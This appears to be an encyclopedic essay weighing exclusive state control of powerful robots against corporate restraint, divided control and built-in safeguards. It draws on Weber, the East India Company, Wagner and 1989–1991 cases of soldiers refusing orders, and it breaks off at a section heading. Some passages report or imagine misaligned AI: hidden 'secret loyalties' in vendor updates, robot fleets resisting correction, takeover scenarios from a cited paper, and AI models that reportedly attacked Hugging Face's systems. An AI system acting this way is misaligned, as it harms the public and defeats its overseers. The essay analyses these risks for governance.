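# Should governments alone control powerful robots? State monopoly compared with other safeguards

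## What a powerful robot is and what exclusive state control would mean

Exclusive state control of powerful robots, or a state monopoly, is a proposed rule that only public authorities may own or command machines strong enough, or numerous enough, to act as an armed force. Most governments already apply a similar rule to heavy weapons. Supporters fear that a private owner could use such machines to defy the police, while critics fear what a government could do with them to its own citizens. The rule is hard to apply to robots because a machine that carries boxes in a warehouse may also be able to carry a weapon, and the firm that built it may keep changing its software for years after the sale. Rival proposals would spread control of robots more widely and rely on the restraint of companies, on several authorities that check one another, or on limits built into the machines.

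### Robots and powerful robots

The International Organization for Standardization's industry vocabulary, *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. A note to the definition counts the control system as part of the robot, which matters when different parties control the body and the software. Lawyers often use a looser definition. Law professor Ryan Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings, 2014) describes robots as physical systems that "sense, process, and act upon the world". Mannes, in *Institutional Options for Robot Governance*, extends a similar definition to software without a body, and asks whether a government bureaucracy might also count as a robot, since it takes in information, processes it and acts. Calo's definition is the useful one for a question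 about physical force because it requires a body.

This definition is still far too wide to base a prohibition on, since it covers robot vacuum cleaners. Calo gives two examples of lawmakers choosing the wrong words. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, in 2011, covered any substitution of artificial intelligence for a human operator. That included ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, so the state had to repeal it and write a new definition. Laws on drones tend to be too narrow, covering robots that fly and take pictures but not robots that climb the side of a building and do the same.

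A powerful robot is a machine, or a fleet under one command, that can use physical force on a scale that police or an army would struggle to stop. Whether a robot approaches that threshold depends on how much force it can exert, how many robots are under the same command, how autonomous it is, and how easily someone can arm it.

Force is the most obvious of these, because a two-tonne vehicle or an explosive charge can do things that a walking machine the weight of a man cannot. Number matters because police can overpower one robot, or ten, but may be unable to stop ten thousand that move together. This applies only if the robots are under one command, since separate owners who disagree would not use them as a single force. Autonomy, the share of its work that a machine does without a human steering it, determines how many people a commander needs. If every robot needs an operator, a large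 fleet needs thousands of people, any of whom may refuse or go to the police. If the robots steer themselves, a handful of people may be enough. Ease of arming is mostly a matter of how much time and expertise it takes to turn a working machine into a weapon.

A very low score on one feature can cancel high scores on the others. Self-steering lawnmowers can be numerous and autonomous but still pose little threat. No single number separates powerful robots from the rest, because the police of a small country might struggle against a force that a large army could quickly destroy.

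### What robots can do in late 2026

Atlas, a humanoid made by the American firm Boston Dynamics, illustrates the physical limits of legged robots. Boston Dynamics' *atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists a height of 1.9 metres, a weight of 90 kilograms, a momentary lift of 50 kilograms and a sustained lift of 30. The battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and the robot can replace it by itself in three minutes. These figures come from a sales document, but they suggest a machine roughly as strong as a fit adult that can work without sleep. Humanoids' judgement is less advanced than their strength. Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, told investors in 2026 that no humanoid can yet do generalised tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online are pre-programmed or remote controlled. Musk has a commercial interest, and he also promised that Tesla's own humanoid, Optimus,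 would be the first to do such tasks, but his statement about current limits applied to Optimus too.

Production is growing fast from a small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Much of the growth came from shops, amusement parks and public transport, while work in factories and warehouses remained mostly experimental. Other counts differ widely. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, a report for China Economic Net, gives an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year. Counterpoint's numbers imply about 22,000 worldwide for the same period. The counters may define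 a humanoid differently, and a rule that took effect above a certain number of machines would face the same difficulty.

Tesla began making its Optimus robot at its Fremont factory in October. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company did not say how many it had finished, that the first robots will collect training data inside Tesla, and that the goal for Fremont is a million robots a year. Targets of this kind deserve some scepticism, but even a small manufacturer can multiply its output quickly. *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, from the Chinese state-linked outlet Global Times, reports that one maker of consumer robots went from its 5,000th machine to its 10,000th in 14 days, and that its prices start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000).

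Wheeled robots are further along. Tesla's driverless taxis had covered nearly two million miles without driver supervision by the end of September, according to company figures in UA.News' *Tesla net profit falls 43% in Q3 2026* (2026). The war in Ukraine is the largest test of ground robots under fire. Unmanned ground vehicles carried out 31,398 missions there in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to the defence ministry's count in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) puts the loads at 200 to 300 kilograms, several times what Atlas can lift.

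Fighting is a smaller but growing part of the work. Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground vehicles to the army, told Rozouvan that only "a very small number" of its machines fight (*Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, 2026). President Zelenskyy has claimed that ground robots and drones once took an enemy position without infantry, but he did not specify the operation (404 Media, *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*). *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive* (Lisunova, 2026) describes heavy drones that carry ground robots 15 to 20 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the robots attack dugouts and sometimes take prisoners. It credits one unit with more than 100 successful operations of this kind, but the article is an appeal for American support, and its figures come largely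 from the Ukrainian side.

Flying robots limit what vehicles and robots can do on the ground. Small explosive drones have made the zone near the front impassable for ordinary vehicles, so Ukraine bought many ground robots, but the same drones attack those too. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted more than 3,000 Russian uncrewed ground vehicles struck by Ukrainian drone units between January and mid-September (*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*, 2026). In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines with no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026).

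The robots that are clearly powerful in late 2026 belong to armies at war. Their power comes from numbers, explosives and the combined use of air and ground machines. Humanoids, which dominate public discussion, have so far been weaker fighters. Opposing armies stop most of these military machines every day, but a police force with pistols and patrol cars would find that much harder.

### Five meanings of control

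The claim that the state should control powerful robots is vague, because control can mean at least five things. Ownership is legal title to the machine. Custody is physical possession, which includes storing and guarding it. Command authority is the recognised power to give the robot orders that it will carry out. Production is the ability to make more robots and spare parts. Control of software updates is the power to change how the machine behaves after delivery.

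States routinely hold some of these without the others. Ukraine owns and commands the vehicles it buys from Tencore, and Tencore builds them. This is the normal arrangement for conventional arms. In Bailes, Schneckener and Wulf's *Revisiting the State Monopoly on the Legitimate Use of Force* (2007), Alyson Bailes, a former British ambassador, writes that private companies make and trade most conventional weapons, and that some governments lease helicopters and aircraft that remain company property. A government with a leased helicopter has custody and command without ownership. Bailes thought that most such arrangements still gave governments "fairly easy means of control". She worried more that private laboratories now make most of the discoveries useful for defence, and that industry is typically ready to use them before governments understand the dangers.

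Most governments do not control the production of humanoid robots. Chinese makers account for about 97% of worldwide shipments, according to the market report cited in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a European or American government banned private humanoids and bought a fleet for its police, it would probably depend on foreign factories or on a few domestic firms that have barely begun production. China gives its makers heavy state backing, but this does not let it command a robot that greets visitors in a foreign shopping centre.

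A state can also have custody of robots without commanding them centrally. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has its own ground-robot company or battalion, and units earn points for successful missions, which they spend on new equipment in an online marketplace. The state owns the whole fleet, but nobody in Kyiv directs it as a single force. A fleet of the same size that answered directly to one office would be politically different, although a register of owners would show no difference between them.

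Software updates are the least familiar of the five and may prove the most important. Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas robot learns a new task, the whole fleet can have the skill immediately. This means that whoever controls the update channel can change thousands of robots at once, remotely and without the knowledge of the people who own and store them. If the control system is part of the robot, as ISO defines it, a state that owns the bodies but cannot inspect or replace the software owns only part of its robots.

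### Weber's monopoly and its exception

The idea behind a state monopoly comes from the sociologist Max Weber. His 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defined the state as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. A burglar who hits a householder does not break this monopoly, because the state treats the blow as a crime. The harder condition is that the claim must succeed. A state that outlawed private robot armies but could not defeat one would have lost its monopoly, even if the law remained in place.

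Advocates of state control sometimes forget that Weber allowed other institutions and individuals to use force to the extent that the state permits it. A bank guard with a licensed pistol does not break the state's monopoly of legitimate force, because his right to shoot comes from the state even though his employer owns the pistol. Exclusive state control is a much stronger demand, because it requires the state to own and command the means of force as well as authorise their use. A government could license private robot guards for every bank in the country and still fully meet Weber's definition of a state. Those who want exclusive state control must therefore also argue that some machines are too dangerous to license.

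International law allows for both state monopoly and regulated private ownership. Bailes reads United Nations Security Council resolution 1540, which outlaws private ownership of and trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction, as governments reasserting a state monopoly. She contrasts it with export licences and safety rules, which limit what firms may do with sensitive goods they are entitled to own.

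In Weber's account, the modern state began when monarchs took the means of war from the nobles who owned them. This ended private armies. But Weber also noted that an army depends personally on a ruler who equips it from his own granaries and armouries.

### Four hard cases

A guard robot with a stun device that a shopping centre owns and runs is armed and may hurt someone, but it is not a powerful robot, because two police officers with a van could deal with it. Exclusive state control of powerful robots would therefore not prohibit it, and Weber's exception covers it if the state grants a licence. An arming ban, which lets people own robots but forbids mounting weapons on them, would prohibit it. If one security firm ran 50,000 of these robots from a single control room, exclusive state control would prohibit the fleet. Each robot would be no more dangerous than before, but the fleet would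 be larger than many police forces.

A law about weapons would not cover a company with a million unarmed humanoids, but such a fleet could still be powerful. Tesla's target for Fremont is a million robots a year, and Musk has talked about the prospect of a "robot army". Few armies have a million members. Robots as strong as Atlas could block roads and occupy power stations without guns. Hands built for human tools may also be able to hold human weapons, although on Musk's account of the state of the art they would use them badly today. How powerful the fleet is depends on how autonomous the robots are and who commands them. If they need a million remote operators, the company relies on workers who may disobey, as any large employer does. It has a force that the state might not be able to stop if the robots all act on one instruction. This could be true even after the company sells them to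 a million households, because it may keep control of their software updates and so still command the whole fleet.

A farmer's crop-spraying drone carries a load along a route and releases it over a chosen spot, as a bomber does. The drone is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Ground robots can be dual use too. Tencore's supply vehicle appeared at a Paris arms fair in June 2026 with a remotely operated weapon mounted on it. A single spraying drone is still not a powerful robot. Requiring public ownership of such drones would burden a great many farmers to stop a few attackers, so registration or licensing seems a better fit. The concern returns if one person can take command of thousands of these drones by buying or hacking them.

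The army robot whose vendor writes its software is the most awkward of the four cases, because exclusive state control is already in place. The state owns, guards and commands the robot, but the vendor builds it and sends its software updates. If an engineer at the vendor, or an intruder in its network, installed a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the robot's apparent master), every legal requirement would still be met, but the state would not control its robot. A rule that covers only ownership and command therefore leaves a gap. To close it, the state would have to write the software itself or be able to inspect and refuse anything the vendor sends. Either would require more technical skill than a ban on private ownership.

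### The threats and the safeguards

Any safeguard must address three threats. A private owner, whether a company, a criminal group or one rich individual, may use robots to coerce others or defy the law. A government, or a faction within it, may turn robots on its own citizens or use them to stay in office unlawfully. The robots may also act against the orders of both owner and government. A mild form of this is already familiar, as Calo notes that robots increasingly show emergent behaviour, meaning useful behaviour that their operators could not anticipate. In the severe form, a fleet pursues an aim nobody gave it and resists correction. A measure that reduces one threat can make another worse. For example, taking robots away from companies weakens private owners but strengthens a government that may misuse them, and it does not fix a fault in software that both would have used.

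The proposals fall into four groups. Under exclusive state control, only public authorities may own or command powerful robots. Restraint by companies relies on the firms that make and run robots to limit what they build, whom they sell to and what uses they allow. Divided control spreads power over robots among several authorities, so that no person or office can use them alone. Built-in safeguards are meant to ensure that robots refuse unlawful orders, or cannot act without valid authorisation, whoever owns them.

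## The case for a state monopoly

Supporters of exclusive state control can build their case from four premises:

1. A large robot fleet is a means of force comparable to an army.
2. Private force that the state cannot overcome threatens everyone's security and the rule of law.
3. Lesser rules fail, because owners can arm or redirect unarmed robots quickly.
4. Public authorities answer to citizens, and private owners do not.

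Therefore, powerful robots belong under public authority alone.

Most people already accept this kind of reasoning for tanks and warships. Robots are more controversial because a firm may have a good commercial reason to want fifty thousand of them, which is hardly ever true of tanks.

### Whether a robot fleet is like an army

On a Tesla earnings call on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk himself compared the company's robots to an army. A shareholder had asked about the difficulty of bringing its Optimus humanoid to market, and Musk ended his answer by asking whether he could be ousted after building an "enormous robot army". According to the quotations in Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*, he wanted "a strong influence" over it, though not control.

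Tesla shareholders were about to vote on the board's proposal to pay Elon Musk up to $1 trillion in stock. Fore (2025) reported in *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* that the plan could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29%. To earn all of it, he would have to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet targets that include a million humanoid robots and a million robotaxis in commercial operation. Shareholders approved the plan on 6 November 2025 with more than 75% of the vote.

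"Army" may have been a figure of speech for a large workforce, and the remark isn't evidence that Optimus can fight. Electrek, which is hostile to Musk, points out that remote operators steered the robots at one launch event and that a robot later failed at serving popcorn. But the remark does suggest that Musk, whose company hopes to build millions of humanoids, sees command of them as a form of power separate from the money, and that he wanted to secure it before the robots existed.

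*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how such a fleet might come to fight a government. The paper collects imagined routes to the death of all or nearly all humans, presented as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts. In one scenario, robotics companies own fleets by 2029 that can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. Most legislatures split along party lines and pass no law about them. Employees come to see their company as their protector, and those who disagree resign. Then spy drones from an authoritarian country enter one company's site. The company destroys them and attacks drone facilities abroad without permission. Its own government sends law enforcement, and the company responds with a covert cyberattack. The government then uses military force, and companies in other countries start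 fighting their governments too. Most people die after one company releases a pathogen.

In this scenario, the company becomes hard to control once it no longer depends on suppliers, well before anyone decides to rebel. The timetable already looks too fast, since it has humanoids doing almost any human job by 2027. The scenario also only partly supports a state monopoly, because in a companion scenario governments command tens of millions of military drones with automatic rules for retaliation, and the drones kill almost everyone with no private army involved.

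A sceptic could object that a million humanoids would not make an army, because an army also needs ammunition, fuel, repair crews and officers who can improvise. The sceptic could add that humanoids are vulnerable. They depend on an electricity grid that the government can switch off, and Ukraine's all-robot attack in November failed against Russian drones.

Supporters can reply that a private fleet only has to outmatch the police, not the army, for long enough to prevent an arrest, hold a building or frighten a legislature. A government may hesitate to use artillery on a depot in the middle of a city, and the fleet can keep growing in the meantime. This reply seems right about the future, but for now only military fleets could outmatch the police, so a state monopoly enacted in 2026 would be a precaution against machines that private owners do not yet have.

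### Private armies and the rule of law

A court can make a company pay damages because officers will eventually seize its property if it refuses. If the company's guards can turn the officers away, the company can ignore the judgment. This affects even people who never come near the guards, because their own contracts and safety depend on the same courts.

The English East India Company had the largest private army of this kind. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 as a trading monopoly, and it hired soldiers to protect its warehouses. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. Those taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory. By 1803, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019), the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army.

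The Crown took over slowly. The Company nearly went bankrupt in the early 1770s, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 in exchange for some supervision. A government Board of Control began to oversee its political decisions in 1784. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833, after which its business was governing India. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled. British forces suppressed the rebellion with great loss of life, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and troops to the Crown. Thousands of its European soldiers protested that they had been transferred without their consent, and many took their discharge. A robot fleet would not protest, which would make both lawful and unlawful transfers of control easier.

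The Company never marched on London. Its shareholders had friends and seats in Parliament, and the people who suffered most from its army lived in India. The case therefore supports the claim about security better than the claim that a private army will overthrow its own government. It also shows that a legislature can tolerate such a force for decades when influential people profit from it. Parliament began supervising the Company 85 years before the transfer to the Crown.

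Wagner, a Russian mercenary company led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned on its own state in June 2023. Earlier that month the defence ministry had told volunteer units in Ukraine to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his fighters occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed. A column drove towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft. It had come within about 200 kilometres of the capital, by Prigozhin's account, when he accepted a deal brokered by Belarus's president. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, a small fraction of Russia's armed forces, but most of the army was in Ukraine and few soldiers along the route tried to stop him. Whether a state can overcome a private force therefore depends partly on where its troops are and whether they will fight.

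An obvious objection to these cases is that governments built both armies. The East India Company had a royal charter, and British regiments fought beside its troops. President Putin said after the mutiny that the state had fully financed Wagner, spending more than 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in one year. Much of Wagner's heavy equipment also came from the Russian military. Perhaps private force becomes dangerous mainly when governments sponsor it, in which case they should stop sponsoring it and leave ordinary owners alone.

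A state monopoly would also prohibit governments from sponsoring private armies. Supporters can argue that robots would make such armies less dependent on the state. Prigozhin needed the state because soldiers and their weapons are expensive and hard to find, and he even recruited in state prisons. A company with a robot factory would need far fewer people and could pay for its fleet by hiring it out as labour. However, Russian law already prohibited mercenaries when the Kremlin was paying Wagner, and a government that finds a private force useful may make an exception to a robot monopoly as well.

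Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution argue in *The Future of Violence* (2015) that robotics, biotechnology and computer networks are giving individuals destructive abilities that only states once had. As these technologies become cheaper, anyone could threaten, or be threatened by, a stranger on another continent. A Hoover Institution essay gives the example of insect-size lethal robots that would let people harm others from great distances with little accountability.

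This adds to the worry about private force, but a monopoly on powerful robots is poorly suited to dealing with it. A single spider can kill somebody, yet the rule would apply only to a person who commanded a great many of them, and by then it might be too late to find out who that was. Cheap weapons of this kind seem to call for tracing, licensing and better defences. Blum and Wittes themselves expect governments to need the help of private companies, many of which run the systems that attackers use.

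### Whether lesser rules would fail

A government could let companies own large fleets of robots but ban weapons on them, or ban certain uses. Such a rule works only if officials can discover and stop a violation before the violator gains much from it. An inspector who visits every three months will arrive, on average, about six weeks after a violation. A workshop can mount a weapon on a supply vehicle in far less time. Redirecting a fleet may take only as long as a software update, and a ban on weapons does not apply to robots that stay unarmed.

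Owners can also be slow to notice what their AI systems are doing. In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software for other developers. OpenAI's technical report (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own models were probably responsible. It moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. These models had no bodies, but a robot fleet could do a good deal of physical damage if it took a week to trace to its owner.

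However, societies allow private ownership of many dangerous machines. On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four airliners in one morning. The United States government then took over passenger screening and required stronger cockpit doors, but it left the aircraft with the airlines. These measures blocked the specific method the attackers had used, and cost much less than nationalising air travel would have.

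Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a scheme for AI developers that would expose problems sooner. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) describes it as legal duties that include independent audits and outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, on the model of bank supervision. Authorities could block a model before identifying an immediate danger. Regulators could try something similar with robots. An inspector in a robot company's control room, with the right to delay any update, might catch a hostile instruction in minutes.

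An inspector's right to block an update does little if the company can ignore it, however good the inspector's access. A bank that defies its supervisor cannot resist by force, but a company whose robot fleet is stronger than the police can. Legislators can prevent this by keeping every private fleet too small to resist, but that limit amounts to a state monopoly on powerful robots.

Rules short of a state monopoly can therefore work for fleets that the police could still defeat, and the premise holds only for larger ones. Much depends on where the government sets the size threshold, and on whether it can tell when several nominally separate fleets obey one person. A low threshold would cover harmless machines. The million robotaxis that Tesla is aiming for would be illegal under a strict reading, even though they are meant only to drive passengers.

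### Who answers to whom

The claim that public authorities are more accountable is made most clearly in the debate over AI. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a state exists to serve all its people and, if democratic, is accountable to them. A company competes for customers and returns money to investors while following regulations. Wroe concludes that a state has a kind of legitimacy that a company, as people now understand it, cannot have.

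Voters and shareholders can both remove a leader, but they are different groups, and citizens have one vote each while shareholders have one per share. Somebody who lives next to a robot depot but owns no stock in the company has no say in who commands the robots. Musk has complained that many index funds vote as two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, recommend, so that these firms in effect control companies like Tesla. If he is right, command over his "robot army" could depend on advisers whose job is to judge what is good for investors. He also said he wanted a stake in the mid-20s per cent range so that shareholders could still fire him if he went "insane". This would be a real check, but the shareholders' savings depend on the company, and they had just voted by three to one to increase his power.

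Legislatures have long used funding to control armies. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so every new Congress can refuse to renew it. A regulator has no such power over a company that pays for its own robots. The East India Company was hardest to control while taxes from Bengal paid for its troops, and Parliament first gained real power over it when that money ran out. A company whose robots paid for themselves through warehouse work would be similarly hard to control.

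Courts bind companies as well as governments, and companies are often easier to sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in late 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company failed to contain its experimental systems, which OpenAI disputes. Citizens who want to sue an army often run into state immunity and official secrecy. Unlike citizens, customers can also take their business elsewhere without waiting for an election, but most of the people whom a robot fleet could harm would not be its customers.

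This argument assumes a working democracy, and many countries do not have one. Voters in a one-party state cannot remove the person who commands its robots. Even a democracy may answer to the wrong people. When the Crown took over the East India Company's army in 1858, control passed from shareholders in London to a Parliament in London. Most of the troops served in India, where no one could vote for that Parliament.

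Supporters have a fairly good answer to part of this objection. Private owners are accountable mainly because public institutions hold them to account. A shareholder whose vote the board ignored would go to court, and the court would rely on the police to enforce its ruling. Corrupt courts fail to restrain either private or state owners, so private ownership does not provide a separate source of accountability when the state's own institutions fail.

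Even with this answer, the premise is false for dictatorships. In democracies it is true of citizen armies, but it may become less true of robot armies, since obedient robots could make a coup easier. The premise also compares public authorities only with private owners, so someone could accept all four premises and conclude that nobody, including the government, should have powerful robots. Supporters of a state monopoly therefore need a further claim, presumably that a country without such robots could not defend itself against a country that had them.

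### The dispute over nationalising AI companies

The closest current debate is about state control of the companies that make AI software. It became prominent in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes or domestic mass surveillance, and the government imposed severe penalties on the company. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, then said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do most of what people can do.

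Senator Bernie Sanders made the most detailed proposal. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its voting rights to block harmful decisions, and the fund could begin by paying every American more than $1,000 in a year. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the tax is justified partly because companies trained their systems on humanity's books, art and code. Democrats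 were in the minority in both houses of Congress when he announced the bill, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* called it "more political posturing than any practical threat".

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted to go further. His column of 30 October 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave with a few oligarchs. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees the matter as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so confiscation without payment would probably fail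 in court, but the sovereignty argument does not depend on withholding payment. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* makes that argument more fully, holding that only the state has power on the same scale as the AI companies.

Altman's own position is less clear. He told Sanders in June that he wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*). By July he was reportedly suggesting a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In the autumn he described three possible arrangements to his staff, which Inc. Russia summarises as an international inspectorate, a joint body for the big laboratories, and a single firm that outgrows all the others. None of them put a national government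 in sole command. By December he and his co-founder Greg Brockman were defending competition as a counterweight to concentrated power. An executive has obvious reasons to prefer a small public stake to a large one, but Altman may also have changed his mind.

Adam Thierer, an opponent of nationalisation, thinks governments make the same mistake whether they own AI companies outright or hold small stakes in them. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting firms try many of them and fail. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and experiments they did not favour would never happen. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* adds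 that public ownership could permanently entrench today's leading companies. It cites Facebook, which politicians wanted to treat as a utility, although the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, worries more about freedom. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him warning that a government AI could enforce ideological conformity, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Kalash is more open to public stakes, but *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a conflict of interest, since a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may investigate a company less aggressively. Kalash would therefore put any stake in a separate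 fund with limited or suspended voting rights.

Ackerman's point about sovereignty applies well to robots, arguably better than to software, because it concerns who can impose their will by force. Sanders's remedy applies poorly to robots because half the shares in a robot company would give the public income and a vote, but the company would still hold the robots, command them and write their updates. A commission could block a bad decision only if it heard about it in time. The argument from humanity's collective knowledge may justify sharing the profits of robots that run on software built on that knowledge, but it has no bearing on who should command them.

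Sacks's fear that officials would rewrite history and curate what people read applies only to systems that handle information. His fear of surveillance and coercion applies more strongly to robots, since a robot can follow a person home and stop him at the door. The conflict of interest that Kalash describes would also be worse, because a government with a monopoly on powerful robots would have to inspect its own fleet. A passive fund would not solve this, since the purpose of the rule is to put the government in command of the robots.

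How much a monopoly would hold back innovation depends on where the threshold is set. Nationalising an AI company affects everything it sells, from coding tools to chatbots, whereas a monopoly on powerful robots would leave households, farms and small firms free to buy and improve most machines. The losses would fall on businesses that gain from very large fleets under one command, such as driverless taxis and warehouse logistics, which may be where robots are most valuable. Governments could reduce the losses by letting private firms design and build the robots, as they do with fighter aircraft, but would then depend on those firms for software.

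Democracies also have long experience of keeping heavy weapons out of private hands but no comparable tradition of owning the country's software, so a robot monopoly is a smaller legal step than the public ownership of AI companies that Sanders and Ackerman want. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, since many robots will run on those companies' models.

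## The case against a state monopoly

The main argument against a state monopoly is that robots could let a ruler coerce a country without relying on other people. Until now, rulers have needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders. Some of these people may refuse, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order. Developers could build a robot force that obeys a single person, and if the state owned every powerful robot, nobody else in the country would have the means to resist that person. A monopoly would therefore make tyranny more likely and harder to end.

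The historical part of this argument has the most evidence behind it, though the record is mixed.

### When soldiers refuse and when they obey

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in communist East Germany, to demand reform. The government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. Some militiamen did not turn up for duty. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The acting head of the party in the district could not get a clear instruction from Berlin and pulled the police back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The crackdown in Leipzig was averted without a mutiny, because officials who did not want to be responsible for a bloodbath waited for a superior to decide, and none did so in time.

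Soldiers and KGB officers refused more directly in Moscow in August 1991. Senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. On paper they commanded one of the largest armed forces in the world. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd around it. But some tank crews went over to him, officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, refused to storm the building, and the plotters gave up on the third day.

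The Tunisian case is less certain. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled the country on 14 January 2011 after four weeks of protests. His police had shot demonstrators but the army had not, and a story spread that its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, had refused an order to fire. Later accounts dispute whether Ben Ali ever gave that order, but it is fairly clear that the army did not step in to keep him in power.

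One general's reluctance achieved very little in Beijing in 1989. Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based near the capital. A six-hour video of his secret trial appeared online in late 2025, and the transcript in Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) uses the video to reconstruct what Xu did. On 18 May 1989 his superiors told him to bring his army into the city to enforce martial law. Xu replied that the protests were a political matter and that the police and the Beijing garrison could deal with them. He warned that good and bad people were mixed in the crowds, and that if the army handled the order badly, its commanders would go down in history as villains. He said he was unwilling to take part.

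Xu still telephoned the order to his army, and the next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead it after all. By then Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had already decided to remove him. The 38th set off without Xu, and crowds blocked it on 20 May. Two weeks later, troops including the 38th shot their way into the centre of Beijing and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Xu told the court that his soldiers would have enforced martial law whether or not he commanded them, and they did enforce it without him. Seven retired generals had also asked in writing for a peaceful solution, and the head of the party, Zhao Ziyang, had declined to enforce martial law. None of this stopped the crackdown, because those who objected either backed down or were easy to replace.

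Syria's army split after protests began in March 2011. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted, and many joined the rebels. The best-equipped units, whose officers came largely from President Bashar al-Assad's own Alawite minority, kept fighting. With Russian and Iranian help, Assad stayed in power through a war that killed around half a million people. When rebels attacked again in late November 2024, his army collapsed in less than two weeks. Enough soldiers had obeyed Assad for thirteen years to keep him in office, and he lost power when they stopped fighting for him.

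Rulers worry about losing control of their armies. According to Torigian, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping blames the Soviet collapse partly on the Communist Party's loss of control over its army. Xi has also claimed in an internal speech that in 1989 "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy", which is hard to reconcile with Xu's court martial.

### How much defections matter

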